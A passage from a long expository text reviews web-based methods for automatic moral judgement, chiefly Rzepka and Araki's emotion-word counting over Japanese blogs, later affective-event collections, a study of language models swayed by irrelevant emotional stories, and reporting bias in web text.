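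These categories mostly reflect the earlier stages, and Komuda and colleagues give an example of how judgement at those stages can go wrong. If a boy's parents ground him for a week for eating sweets before dinner, but only for a day for killing his hamster, he will conclude that eating the sweets was worse. A program that counts penalties can make the same mistake. The researchers also mention that assassins get paid, which a program might record as a reward.

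### Turning counts into a verdict

The last step converts the ranking into "good", "bad" or "ambiguous". Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) give the full rule in *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment*. If the search finds fewer than three matching words, the program gives no verdict. If one category has more than half the matches, that category alone decides. If the top two together have more than half, both count, and otherwise the top three do. The verdict is "bad" if more than two-thirds of the deciding categories are negative, "good" if more than two-thirds are positive, and "ambiguous" otherwise. For stealing money, anger and sadness together have five of the nine matches and both are negative, so the rule gives "bad".

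By 2015 Rzepka and Araki were using a simpler rule. Their program counts all the positive and negative word matches and compares the larger share with a threshold. If it finds 12 positive words and 28 negative ones, 70% are negative. It then judges the act bad at a threshold of two-thirds, but ambiguous at 80%, the highest threshold they tried.

### What the first searches found

Komuda and colleagues tried their program on 100 phrases, from eating a hamburger to killing a man. They did not yet compare the results with human ratings. They had surveyed men aged 20 to 35 about twelve situations, but the men agreed completely on only about 11% of answers, so the researchers set the survey aside and published a selection of the program's results with comments.

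Some of these results are unsurprising. For "someone has killed a man", 32 of the 97 emotion words expressed fear. For a son marrying, 88 of 99 expressed joy and another 8 expressed liking. But for "killing 3 people" the program found only five emotion words, two of anger and one of joy. The researchers suggested that the joy might come from a video game review, since shooting three enemies in a game is better than shooting two. Under the rule they published in 2013, the judgement would have depended on both anger and joy. Because one is negative and the other positive, killing three people would have been ambiguous.

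Five words are too few for any verdict, and the same problem can arise with any detailed phrase, because the more precisely a phrase describes an act, the fewer people have written exactly that phrase. Details such as the number of victims can matter a great deal to a moral judgement, but including them leaves the program with less text to use.

More text did not always help, as some of the other results show.

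| Act | Leading emotions | Leading consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Eating beef | joy 14, excitement 8, fear 7 (of 48) | punishment |
| Eating pork | joy 10, excitement 7 (of 23) | agreement |
| Killing a criminal | joy 8, excitement 8, fear 7 (of 39) | punishment |
| Having sex | joy 17, liking 16 (of 41) | punishment |
| Deceiving somebody | joy 12, fear 10 (of 37) | forgiveness |
| Telling a lie | joy 12, dislike 11, sadness 10 (of 61) | punishment |

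It is hard to believe that Japanese people punish one another for eating beef but not pork. Joy at deceiving somebody is more plausible, since a successful deception may well please the deceiver, but the program counts this joy in favour of deception. A moral judgement depends on who feels what, and a count of words near a phrase does not show that.

Komuda and colleagues saw the problem and wanted to consider every act from the viewpoints of the person who does it, the person it is done to and a spectator. When they searched separately for firing somebody and for being fired, the most common emotion was fear for the employer (7 of 40 words) and sadness for the employee (6 of 25). The difference makes sense, but in both searches the leading emotion was ahead by only one word.

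### The test against a panel

Rzepka wrote a fast, simple version of the program for Japanese national television, which wanted a live demonstration of a robot that follows the majority. In the blog post *Ethics without semantics* (2012), he explained that he never took this version seriously because it dealt with meaning only superficially. In its first proper test, he compared its answers with the opinions of nine of his students and was surprised that almost 80% were correct when it used emotion words and about 70% when it used social consequences.

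*Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) describes the test in detail. The researchers used 72 acts, based on cases from ethics textbooks and milder variants, such as eating a cow as well as killing one. Seven Japanese raters aged 22 to 29, six of them men, scored each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical) or marked it as dependent on context. The researchers counted an act as bad if its average was below −2.5, good if it was above +2.5 and ambiguous in between. They classed 30.5% of the acts as ambiguous. The cut-offs are rather strict, since an act that all seven raters scored at −2 would count as ambiguous even though they agreed it was somewhat wrong.

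| Version of the program | Verdicts that matched the panel |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 55.1% |
| Search engine, only on acts the blog version also judged | 62.5% |
| Blogs, full emotion dictionary | 40.7% |
| Blogs, trimmed emotion lexicon | 77% |
| Blogs, consequence lexicon | 70.3% |

The search engine's recall, the share of acts for which it found enough text to judge, was 72%. But it was slow, and Yahoo limited the number of searches, so the researchers switched to their own copy of a Japanese blog service, which held much less text. Komuda and colleagues report that with the original five verb endings, the program then found consequences for only six acts. The researchers instead searched for the verb's stem alone, which matches many of its forms. This doubled the recall they had obtained with the verb's basic form, but recall was still well below the search engine's.

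Moving to blogs improved accuracy partly because the blog version left out difficult acts. When Rzepka and Araki scored the search engine only on the acts that the blog version could judge, its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 62.5%, which closed about a third of the gap to the blog version's 77%.

The word list made the largest difference. Many of Nakamura's literary expressions were archaic. Rzepka and Araki kept the 145 most frequent of the 1,677 then in use, mainly to save time, and the average search fell from 40.3 seconds to 7.1. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 77%. Both runs used the same blogs and the same acts, so the improvement came from the designers' choice of words and not from the crowd's wisdom.

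Rzepka thought emotion words did better than social consequences because people are more emotional in blogs, and he expected consequences to do better with newspaper text. This is a sensible guess, but the program judged so few acts that the small difference between the two figures doesn't need an explanation.

The published accounts of the test differ slightly. The 2012 paper has seven raters and 72 acts, the 2013 paper has nine raters and 69 acts, and the 2015 paper has seven raters and 68 acts. The age range, scale and cut-offs are the same in all three, so they seem to describe one test at different stages. The differences would not change the results much, but these were small, informal trials.

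*Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* (Rzepka and Araki, 2013) reported similar figures for a larger list of acts. With 127 phrases and nine causal endings, precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) was 78.2% for emotions and 70.5% for social consequences. This version also searched the text before the act for motives, using a list of human instincts. Rzepka himself judged the motives it found and accepted 75% of them, though the program had attributed cheating on a partner to parental instinct and travelling by plane to repulsion.

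### Reading the sentences more carefully

When the program searches for the verb's stem without the causal ending, it can mistake something that came before the act for a consequence of it. Rzepka and Araki give the example of a man who was unhappy for a long time until he married a nice girl. The program would treat "unhappy" as a result of the marriage and judge the act less favourably.

Negation was another difficulty, because "don't like" should not count as "like". Komuda and colleagues tried discarding every sentence that contained a negation, but this significantly reduced the number of correct verdicts. They do not explain why, but the rule must also have discarded many useful sentences in which the negation had nothing to do with the feeling.

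In 2015 Rzepka and Araki rebuilt the program to deal with both problems. It searched the same 5.5-billion-word blog corpus for 15 forms of each verb that add a meaning like "if" or "because", and took up to 100 snippets for each. It counted a word only if the word came after the act, ignored it if the same part of the sentence contained a negation, and counted identical sentences from one blog only once. It also replaced emoticons with full stops, because Japanese bloggers often use them to end a sentence.

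To compare the versions, the researchers used the F-score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (P) with recall (R):

F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The score is low if either P or R is low, so a program cannot do well by answering only the easiest questions. The added grammar slightly lowered the program's score on 68 acts, from 0.467 to 0.445. But it also reduced the mistakes that worried the researchers most from six to two. In these mistakes, the program calls an act good and the panel calls it bad, or the reverse.

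The new program judged all six of the acts that the old one had got wrong correctly or nearly correctly, but it made two new mistakes. The first was "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described its consequences were writing about how their pets had reacted. The feelings were probably real, but the program had no way to tell that they belonged to cats and dogs. Rzepka and Araki point out that sorting those affected into humans, animals and objects would not be enough, because most people care more about their mother than about a stranger.

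The program's second mistake was to judge "preventing war" as bad. It had found few examples, and in one of them the blogger argued that preventing wars takes more than telling children that war is a misery and a tragedy. Those two negative words tipped the result. The researchers blamed the small number of examples, the quotation inside the sentence and one of the 15 verb forms, *tame*, which can express a purpose as well as a cause.

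A deeper reason for this mistake may be that people usually explain why it is good to prevent, cure or rescue by describing the harm that would otherwise occur. A program that counts unpleasant words near an act will tend to find many around vaccination, firefighting and comforting the bereaved. Adding more blogs would not fix this, since their writers are likely to mention the harm too. The program would have to work out that the war causes the misery and that preventing it avoids that misery.

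For some acts, the program gave no verdict. It found sentences about killing a president, but none of them contained a word from either lexicon, so it had nothing to count. Komuda and colleagues accepted low recall in a program that talks to people, because ignoring an immoral remark seems more natural than misjudging it. That is reasonable in conversation but less reassuring in a robot that is deciding what to do. The program gives no verdict on most acts, and the robot's designers must choose whether it should go ahead or stop in those cases.

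The 2015 paper also gave half a point when the program answered "ambiguous" and the panel said "good" or "bad", or the other way round. Some credit is fair because such an error is less serious than a reversal, but half a point rewards caution rather generously. If 30.5% of acts are ambiguous, as they were for the 2012 panel, a program that always answers "ambiguous" gets full marks for those and half marks for the rest. It scores about 65% without using any blog text, and it never reverses a verdict. Widening the margin to 80% makes a program answer "ambiguous" more often, so the fall in reversals that Rzepka and Araki observed at wider margins is not evidence of better judgement.

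### What agreement with the panel can show

In 2014 Rzepka and Araki wrote that they had confirmed the accuracy of their approach in 77.8% of cases. How much confidence that deserves depends first on the number of acts the program judged. For an accuracy of 77% on 50 acts, the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 50) ≈ 0.06

and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that distance on either side, from 65% to 89%. The consequence lexicon's 70.3% lies well inside this range, so the test gives little reason to prefer one lexicon to the other.

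The blog program probably judged about 50 of the 127 phrases in the 2013 test, since a precision of 78.2% and an F-score of 0.52 imply a recall of about 39%. The 2012 test was probably smaller. Komuda and colleagues also give the program an F-score of 0.52, which would mean that it judged about 27 of their 69 acts. With 27 acts, the interval runs from 61% to 93%.

Even this is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the acts as independent trials. Killing a pig and killing a cow are hardly independent, since a program that misreads the verb will get both wrong. The researchers had removed some near-duplicates from their original list, such as killing two, three or four people, but many of the remaining acts are still similar.

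They also chose the settings after seeing how well each one did. The 77% figure comes from the best of several versions, all tested on the same acts. By 2015 they had added phrases such as "being killed" to the consequence lexicon because this improved performance, and had deleted some characters that had caused trouble in 2012. This is a normal way to develop a program, but a program usually scores higher on the acts used to adjust it than on new ones.

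The researchers collected new acts for the 2015 paper. Two male students of information science, both 23, made up 139 phrases and rated each other's, which brought the list to 207 after duplicates were removed. The students had seen the old list and tended to imitate it. One of them combined "driving a car" with "eating a cow" to get "eating a car", an unrealistic act. A better test would have used acts that people had considered doing at home.

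Rzepka and Araki did not report a comparison with a very simple program, such as one that always answers "bad". That program might match the panel quite often on a list that includes killing a child, stealing a car and causing a war, so it is hard to say how much of the 77% came from reading blogs.

The raters judged the phrases on different grounds. Some thought "driving a car" was moral because it is useful and gives pleasure, while others thought of accidents. Eating a pig could be rated "ambiguous" because some people in the world consider it wrong. The researchers concluded that short phrases are difficult to judge and that very short stories would work better. If people do not agree on what a phrase describes, a program can match their average rating without understanding the act.

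The tests provide some evidence for the Hokkaido proposal. The program had no moral rules, but with a list of 145 common emotion words it agreed with young Japanese raters about three-quarters of the time when it gave a verdict. Rzepka and Araki took this as a sign that most bloggers have "healthy common sense". That seems right for the acts they tested. But the raters disagreed outright about only a few acts, such as taking revenge and going to a love hotel, so the tests mostly covered questions where the majority view is easy to find and few people would dispute it.

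### English, Chinese and the limits of word lists

Rzepka and Araki continued with the method in *What People Say?* (2017), which describes it as web-based casuistry. Casuistry means settling a moral question by comparing it with particular cases, and here the cases come from web text.

Rzepka, Li and Araki extended the program, which had worked only in Japanese, to English and Chinese in *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (2018), partly to see whether a machine could acquire moral rules that hold everywhere. Rzepka reports in *Development of a System for Collecting Context Data* (2022), a final report on a research grant, that the English and Chinese versions each agreed with human judges more than 65% of the time, compared with 85% for the Japanese version.

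The Japanese version's higher accuracy does not establish that Japanese bloggers are a better guide to morals than English or Chinese ones, because the researchers had been adjusting that version for years and the other two were first attempts. Rzepka's report gives no number of acts or judges for any language, so the gap could reflect the lexicons, the texts, the judges or chance. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the cultures disagree. Two programs can each match their own country's judges 65% of the time while giving the same verdict on every act or different verdicts on many.

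The same report compares word lists with zero-shot classification, in which a language model classifies a text without having seen any labelled examples. Rzepka found the word lists more precise, but they often had no matches to count and could not handle an input with much context. He later turned to collecting labelled examples from people.

More recent work is less favourable to word lists. *Beyond English* (Cheng and Hale, 2025) tested several ways of measuring the moral concerns expressed in Chinese text. Chinese word lists, and English tools applied to machine translations, were insufficient for complex moral assessments and often lost cultural information. Language models did better. The study measured the moral content of passages rather than judging acts, but the Hokkaido programs depended on the same ability. To measure what bloggers think of preventing war, a program has to count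 a blogger who calls war a misery as being in favour of preventing it.

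## Collecting what events make people feel

The Hokkaido programs could recognise a feeling only if a blogger had named it with a word in the programs' lexicon. But people often describe an event and leave the reader to infer the feeling. Someone who writes "I travelled a long way to the shop and it was closed" is disappointed, though the sentence contains no word for disappointment. Other researchers, mostly interested in conversation and stories rather than ethics, have collected many such events from the web and the feelings they usually cause.

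### Why feelings might carry moral information

Rzepka and Araki based their program mainly on emotion, partly because of empathy. People wince when they see somebody else get hurt, and they hoped that the average of people's written reactions could play a similar role for a machine. They also drew on Haidt and Bentham, whose theories require different kinds of data.

Haidt (2001) begins *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, forgetting the contraception, and emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but just know it is. Haidt concludes that a feeling usually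 causes the verdict, and that people reason mainly to persuade others, as a lawyer builds a case. He calls this theory social intuitionism.

In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. If this is true of moral judgement in general, a program with data on how an act makes onlookers feel can predict their verdict without working out who gets hurt.

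Haidt's theory may not be true in general. *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), a review, points out that most tests of the theory used disgusting acts. People feel disgust at the mere fact that somebody has broken a norm, whereas their anger depends on what the person intended and is easier for them to justify. The theory is therefore better supported for cases about flags and pets than for theft or injury, which matter more to a household robot. Haidt also stresses that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions in public policy and public health can have disastrous results.

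For Bentham, pleasure and pain make an act good or bad, so feelings are more than a clue to people's verdicts. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed seven dimensions for measuring pleasure and pain. In 2009, Rzepka and colleagues planned to estimate all seven from text, starting with two.

| Dimension | What it measures | Plan in the 2009 design |
|---|---|---|
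| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | Later, from how the people involved are related |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Later, from how long the act goes on |
| Certainty | How likely it is | Later, from verb forms that mean "perhaps" |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | Last, because it needs a harder analysis of time |
| Fecundity | The chance that more feelings of the same kind follow | First |
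| Purity | The chance that feelings of the opposite kind do *not* follow | First |
| Extent | How many people it affects | Later, from the number of people mentioned |

Bentham's procedure starts by adding up all the pleasures an act gives one person, both immediately and later, and subtracting all the pains. It then repeats this for everyone else the act affects and adds up the results. He did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement, but thought that the closer people came to it, the more exact their judgements would be.

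The 2009 program estimated fecundity and purity by counting emotion words in the text that followed an act. But both depend on what the person felt at first. In Bentham's terms, joy after a holiday makes the first pleasure fecund, while joy after a visit to the dentist makes the first pain impure. Counting joyful words doesn't distinguish these cases, so the program would need to find the first feeling separately. By 2014 Rzepka and Araki also had a program that recognised how long events last and a simple method of counting the people involved.

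A program based on Haidt's theory needs data on how onlookers feel about an act, while one based on Bentham's needs data on how everyone affected feels. The large collections described below mostly record the feelings of one person, the writer to whom something happened.

### Turning a sentence into a stored fact

In *Emotion Classification Using Massive Examples Extracted from the Web*, Tokuhisa, Inui and Matsumoto (2008) wanted a computer to chat sympathetically with, for example, an elderly person living alone. It should say "that's really sad" about a dead parrot, but "you're worried about that" to someone who may have left the house unlocked.

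One example is the Japanese for "I was disappointed that it suddenly started raining." The program looks for a main clause built around one of 349 emotion words and finds "disappointed", which its lexicon lists under disappointment, one of ten emotions. It then checks whether any of eight Japanese connectives, with meanings such as "because" and "that", joins another clause to the main clause. It stores that other clause, "it suddenly started raining", as an event that provokes disappointment.

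The stored fact no longer includes the person who was disappointed or what they had planned to do. The same rain might delight a farmer in a dry summer.

To respond to a new sentence, the program finds the stored events with the most similar wording and adds up their similarity scores for each emotion, which is another form of following the majority. In the paper's illustration, the closest match provoked disappointment and scored 0.75. Three weaker matches provoked loneliness and scored 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63, a total of 2.0, so the program answered "loneliness" even though the most relevant example provoked disappointment.

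The program extracted about 1.3 million events from 500 million sentences of Japanese web text. One person who had not helped build the collection checked a random sample of 2,000. The program's positive or negative labels were correct for 57.0% of these events and wrong for 9.1%. For the other 33.9%, whether the label was correct depended on the context. One of these was "there is a lot of Chinese cabbage", which the program had stored as a happy event. The specific emotion was right for 49.4% of the sample and wrong for 26.2%.

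The collection is also uneven, with 387,275 events for happiness but only 8,478 for anger, which is less than 1% of the total. If anger is the emotion that responds to people's intentions, the collection has the fewest events for the emotion that would be most useful for moral judgement.

Noisy examples can still train a useful program. Tokuhisa and colleagues trained one to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative before choosing an emotion. On their larger test, this reduced what they called fatal errors, such as congratulating somebody who is sad, from 30% to 17%. That is a large improvement, but users would soon tire of a companion program that made such errors in about one response in six.

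### Spreading feelings from one event to another

Sentences that name both a feeling and its cause are convenient but fairly rare. Ding and Riloff (2016), in *Acquiring Knowledge of Affective Events from Blogs using Label Propagation*, also used the sentences around an event. They took 872,805 English personal blog posts and reduced each event to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "I, see, sunset". They kept the 40,608 events that occurred at least 50 times.

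A separate program marked emotional sentences as positive (+1) or negative (−1), and every event started at 0. Each event's score then became the weighted average of the scores of the sentences it appeared in. Suppose "I, see, sunset" appears in three sentences with equal weight, two of them positive and one unmarked. Its score after one round is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, about 0.67. In the next round, the unmarked sentence picks up some of this score and can pass it on to other events. The fullest version also linked neighbouring sentences and linked events that appeared in the same post.

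Ding and Riloff removed events that contained openly emotional words, since existing programs could recognise those, and asked three crowd workers to label the highest-ranked of the rest. The program correctly classified 90.0% of its top 100 events and 82.8% of its top 460. Much of this accuracy came from assuming that pleasant events occur in cheerful sentences. Averaging the scores of the sentences around each event, without spreading scores any further, gave 86.0% and 80.0%.

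Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. The program labelled "we, have, weather" positive because bloggers write "we had nice weather" and it had dropped the adjective. The events it classified correctly include breaking a toe, losing a job, finding a bargain and having a cookout. Of the top 460 events, 377 were labelled negative and 83 positive.

Saito, Murawaki and Kurohashi (2019), in *Minimally Supervised Learning of Affective Events Using Discourse Relations*, started with only 30 emotion words, 15 positive and 15 negative, and about 100 million sentences of Japanese web text. They used the links between clauses to infer whether events are positive or negative. In "I won the game, so I'm glad", the word "glad" is positive and the link is causal, so winning the game is probably positive too. A link such as "although" reverses the inference. If people go on a picnic although they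 are worried about the weather, the worry is negative, so the picnic is probably positive.

The method can also learn from pairs in which neither event contains one of the 30 words. The researchers trained a neural network to give each event *x* a score *p*(*x*) between −1 and 1. For two events joined by a causal link, the training penalty includes

(*p*(*x*₁) − *p*(*x*₂))²

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. For events joined by "although", the minus sign becomes a plus, so the penalty is smallest when the scores are opposite. If the network gives "there is no heating" −0.6 and "I am cold" −0.8, the penalty for this causal pair is only 0.04. A network could avoid both penalties by scoring everything 0, so the researchers added a third penalty for scores close to 0.

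The best version matched the positive or negative label of 86.6% of 100,000 test events, where guessing would get half right. Training on 600,000 labelled events from the same collection as the test raised this to 93.3%. The collection took its labels from the layout and wording of web pages and includes complaints such as "there is no parking lot", so the test partly measures whether the network can recognise a bad review. Still, the network had learned some subtle differences, scoring getting lost at −0.77 and not getting lost at +0.84, though nobody had taught it about negation.

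Saito and colleagues found causal links less reliable than links made with "although". A common exception was a problem that leads to a good solution, as in "there is a weak point, so I try to improve it". The causal rule moves the two scores closer together, so the solution is rated worse than it should be. The Hokkaido program had made a similar mistake when it judged preventing war to be bad.

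The accuracy figures from the three studies are not comparable. Tokuhisa and colleagues checked a random sample of all their stored events and allowed for events that depend on context. Ding and Riloff checked about 1% of their events, those their program rated with the highest confidence. Saito and colleagues limited their network to two answers, positive or negative. The lowest figure, 57.0%, may therefore be the best estimate of how accurate the result would be if a robot looked up an everyday event.

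For a later study, *Weakly Supervised Induction of Affective Events by Optimizing Semantic Consistency*, Ding and Riloff (2018) had three people label 1,500 random events from nearly 1.4 million blog posts. The labellers marked 62% of the usable events as neutral. They could also mark an event as mixed, meaning that some people would welcome it and others would not, but a majority did so only once. Mixed labels may have been so rare because the researchers kept only events that concerned the blogger, the blogger's family or nobody in particular. They dropped events that mentioned only other people, so as not to confuse a stranger's experience with the blogger's. This makes sense for studying bloggers, but it removes many of the people whom a moral judgement has to consider.

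### Where feeling and moral value part

Even if a program had exact data on how every event makes the writer feel, it would still have to infer "this is wrong" from "this feels bad", and that inference fails in some ordinary cases.

An event can make people sad without anyone having done wrong, as when somebody's grandmother dies of pneumonia. Ding and Riloff's labellers marked a dog's death as negative, which correctly describes how people feel about it. But a program that treated "negative" as "wrong" would blame the dog for dying. It could avoid this by judging only events that somebody chose to bring about, and by giving more weight to anger than to sadness. Anger isn't always a sign of wrongdoing either, since bereaved people sometimes get angry at doctors who did everything they could.

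Revenge can feel very good. A man who lets down his neighbour's tyres after a quarrel may write that he is delighted, and a program will store getting even as a happy event. The neighbour is furious but writes only that "somebody let down my tyres". The program stores this as a separate event because it has no information linking the two sentences to the same act. Bentham's calculus would weigh the neighbour's anger against the man's delight, but only after somebody had linked the two accounts. Even then, if a thousand strangers enjoyed reading the story, the total pleasure might outweigh the neighbour's anger.

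Surgery has the opposite problem, because it hurts but is often the right thing to do. Bentham's method deals with this well. If an operation causes 30 units of pain and fear now and brings 100 units of pleasure over the following years, the balance is +70. But the later pleasure is hard to find in text. A patient may write about the pain the next day and about a hiking holiday two years later, without mentioning the operation again. Saito and colleagues' causal rule could make matters worse. Given the sentence "my appendix was inflamed, so I had an operation", it would push the operation's score towards that of the inflamed appendix.

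Firing somebody affects several people differently. The manager may dread it, the employee may be miserable, and colleagues may be relieved or outraged. Adding up everyone's feelings is better than using only one person's, but it can still miss what matters. An employee fired for stealing and one fired for reporting a theft may be equally upset, and their managers equally nervous. To tell the two cases apart, the program has to know why the manager fired the employee.

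Onlookers who know the reason will probably feel differently about the two dismissals, as Haidt's theory predicts. Their reactions are therefore a better guide to people's verdicts than the feelings of the manager or the employee. These reactions can still mislead, as they may in the case of Julie and Mark, where onlookers condemn something that the story specifies hurt nobody. More data about feelings cannot settle whether that condemnation is a mistake, because that is a moral question.

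A program could reduce these errors by storing more with each feeling, including who had it, their part in the event and the reason for the action. It would then need far more text about each kind of event. Tokuhisa and colleagues' program stored only the event and the emotion, and still had few examples of anger.

### Irrelevant feelings

Language models learn about emotions from their training text, without a separate collection of events. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported that a language model contains internal patterns that tend to become active in situations people associate with a particular emotion. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and tests whether emotional material unrelated to the question can influence a model's moral judgement.

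The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse somebody from a duty. One pleasant story describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of sweat and urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. They put each story before a moral question, with the word "Later" between them, and asked the model which of two actions it would take. In 687 of the questions, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver rather than ignoring them.

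For these clear cases, the table gives each model's average probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule over the one that broke it.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
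| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The study's headline result is that irrelevant emotional material can shift a model's moral judgements by over 30%. That result comes from Llama, whose figure fell by about 30 percentage points after an unpleasant story. But a neutral story about brushing one's hair or getting ready for work lowered it by about 20 points, so most of the fall came from adding any story. Qwen provides better evidence that emotion matters, because neutral stories made almost no difference to its figure while unpleasant ones lowered it by nearly 12 points. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four models, moved by about one point. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is now.

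Unpleasant stories also made the smaller models' judgements of other people harsher. On 500 everyday situations from the collection of judgements behind Delphi, Qwen gave "It's wrong" an average probability of 16.9% after a neutral story and 33.1% after an unpleasant one. But on longer posts from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's quarrels, the probability it gave to blaming only the poster fell from 48.5% with no story to 22.1% after a neutral story and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. A bad mood does not explain this drop, and the model seems sensitive to extra text in ways that are hard to predict.

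Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and noise made them less helpful. The evidence that such influences change people's moral judgements is weaker. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that unrelated disgust made judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations, and that the effect disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. A bad smell described in a story may therefore affect the judgements of models like Qwen more than a real smell affects people's.

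Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case Qwen reasoned that an earlier unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training text may often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. Qwen's guess is a reasonable prediction of what an irritable person might do, but it does not justify choosing the worse action.

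## How reliable common sense from the web is

The Hokkaido method relies on web text for both feelings and facts, such as that noise usually wakes babies. Early experience with search engines gave some reason to doubt the web as a source of such facts. In 2003 a group of computer scientists built a program to answer television quiz questions. It combined words from the question with words from each possible answer, searched Google for the combinations and chose the answer with the most results. In *Fish Leg Counts*, Giberson quotes David Pennock, one of the group, as recalling that the program did well on obscure questions and failed mostly on the easy ones. Hardly anybody had written down how many legs a fish has, although the year of Mozart's birth was easy to find on the web.

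### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called this problem reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" raises the count for breathing to only 1.9 million. The phrase "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

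Web text can misrepresent how common things are for two reasons. First, people leave out what their readers already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as part of cooperative conversation. Few people would mention that a man has two legs, but many would mention that he has one. Second, people write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, there were 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, but plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often in the web text studied.

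What interests people depends partly on whom they care about. Gordon and Van Durme point out that reports of a forest fire cover the people it killed and the homes it destroyed, but seldom mention the chipmunks. A program that judges acts by the harm people describe will therefore hardly count harm to those whom writers ignore.

### Rare in text but common in life

The number of written accounts of a type of event equals the number of times it happens multiplied by the average number of accounts per occurrence. Ranking events by number of accounts therefore correctly ranks how often they happen only if that average does not vary much between events. The invented figures below, for a town of 10,000 households over one year, show what can happen if it does.

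| Event | Times it happens | Accounts per occurrence | Accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the kitchen on fire | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Burning the dinner | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| Boiling a kettle | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Vacuuming the fish tank | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The first three events are in exactly the wrong order, and boiling a kettle has as many accounts as vacuuming a fish tank. Rzepka and Araki wanted their program to ignore acts that people mention too rarely, but no threshold can separate these two acts. With a threshold of 20 accounts, the robot would refuse to boil a kettle, and with a threshold of five it would accept both. The program would have to detect from the text of the accounts that people regretted vacuuming their fish tanks.

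Consequences suffer from the same distortion. Suppose an act goes badly with probability b, and people are k times as likely to write about it when it does. The share of accounts that describe a bad outcome is then

kb / (kb + 1 − b)

If climbing a tree ends in a fall one time in 20, and people are 50 times as likely to write about a fall as about a safe descent, then 72% of the written accounts (2.5 / 3.45) will describe falls. Because this is more than two-thirds, a program with the Hokkaido rule would judge tree-climbing bad, even though it goes well 19 times out of 20.

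The bias can be useful. Gordon and Van Durme note that text frequencies may help a program pick out the conclusions that matter, and a robot should give more attention to kitchen fires than to kettles. But deciding whether a risk is worth taking also requires knowing how often things go wrong, which text frequencies don't show.

They suggest looking for sentences in which an expectation failed, much as Vanderwende did. "I hadn't slept in days", for instance, implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Such sentences are better evidence than plain counts, but there are few of them.

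### Do language models correct the bias?

Language models combine information from many contexts, so they might fill in some of what writers leave out. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three models of the time with American statistics on how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models gave better estimates than word counts for some frequent actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. The models had a larger overall error, between 3.08 and 3.77 compared with 2.94 for the counts, where 0 is a perfect match. When prompted for the result of a man turning on a tap, one model produced running water in some attempts and a spray of the man's blood in another.

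Larger models did better on simple facts. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects and compared the answers with people's. Word counts gave the right colour for 36.3% of the objects, and the best model gave it for 64.9%. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the best model reached 82.3%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgements but, beyond a certain size, stopped moving closer to the word counts.

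Events have proved harder for language models than colours. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models give low probabilities to impossible events, which hardly ever appear in text, but are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Later tests cast doubt on how well models handle impossible events too. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave 35 base models pairs of sentences, one describing an impossible event and the other an unusual but possible one. In one pair, either a brake or an explorer gives a car a parking ticket. When the impossible sentence contained the word more closely related to the context, as "brake" is to "car", every model performed at or below chance. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

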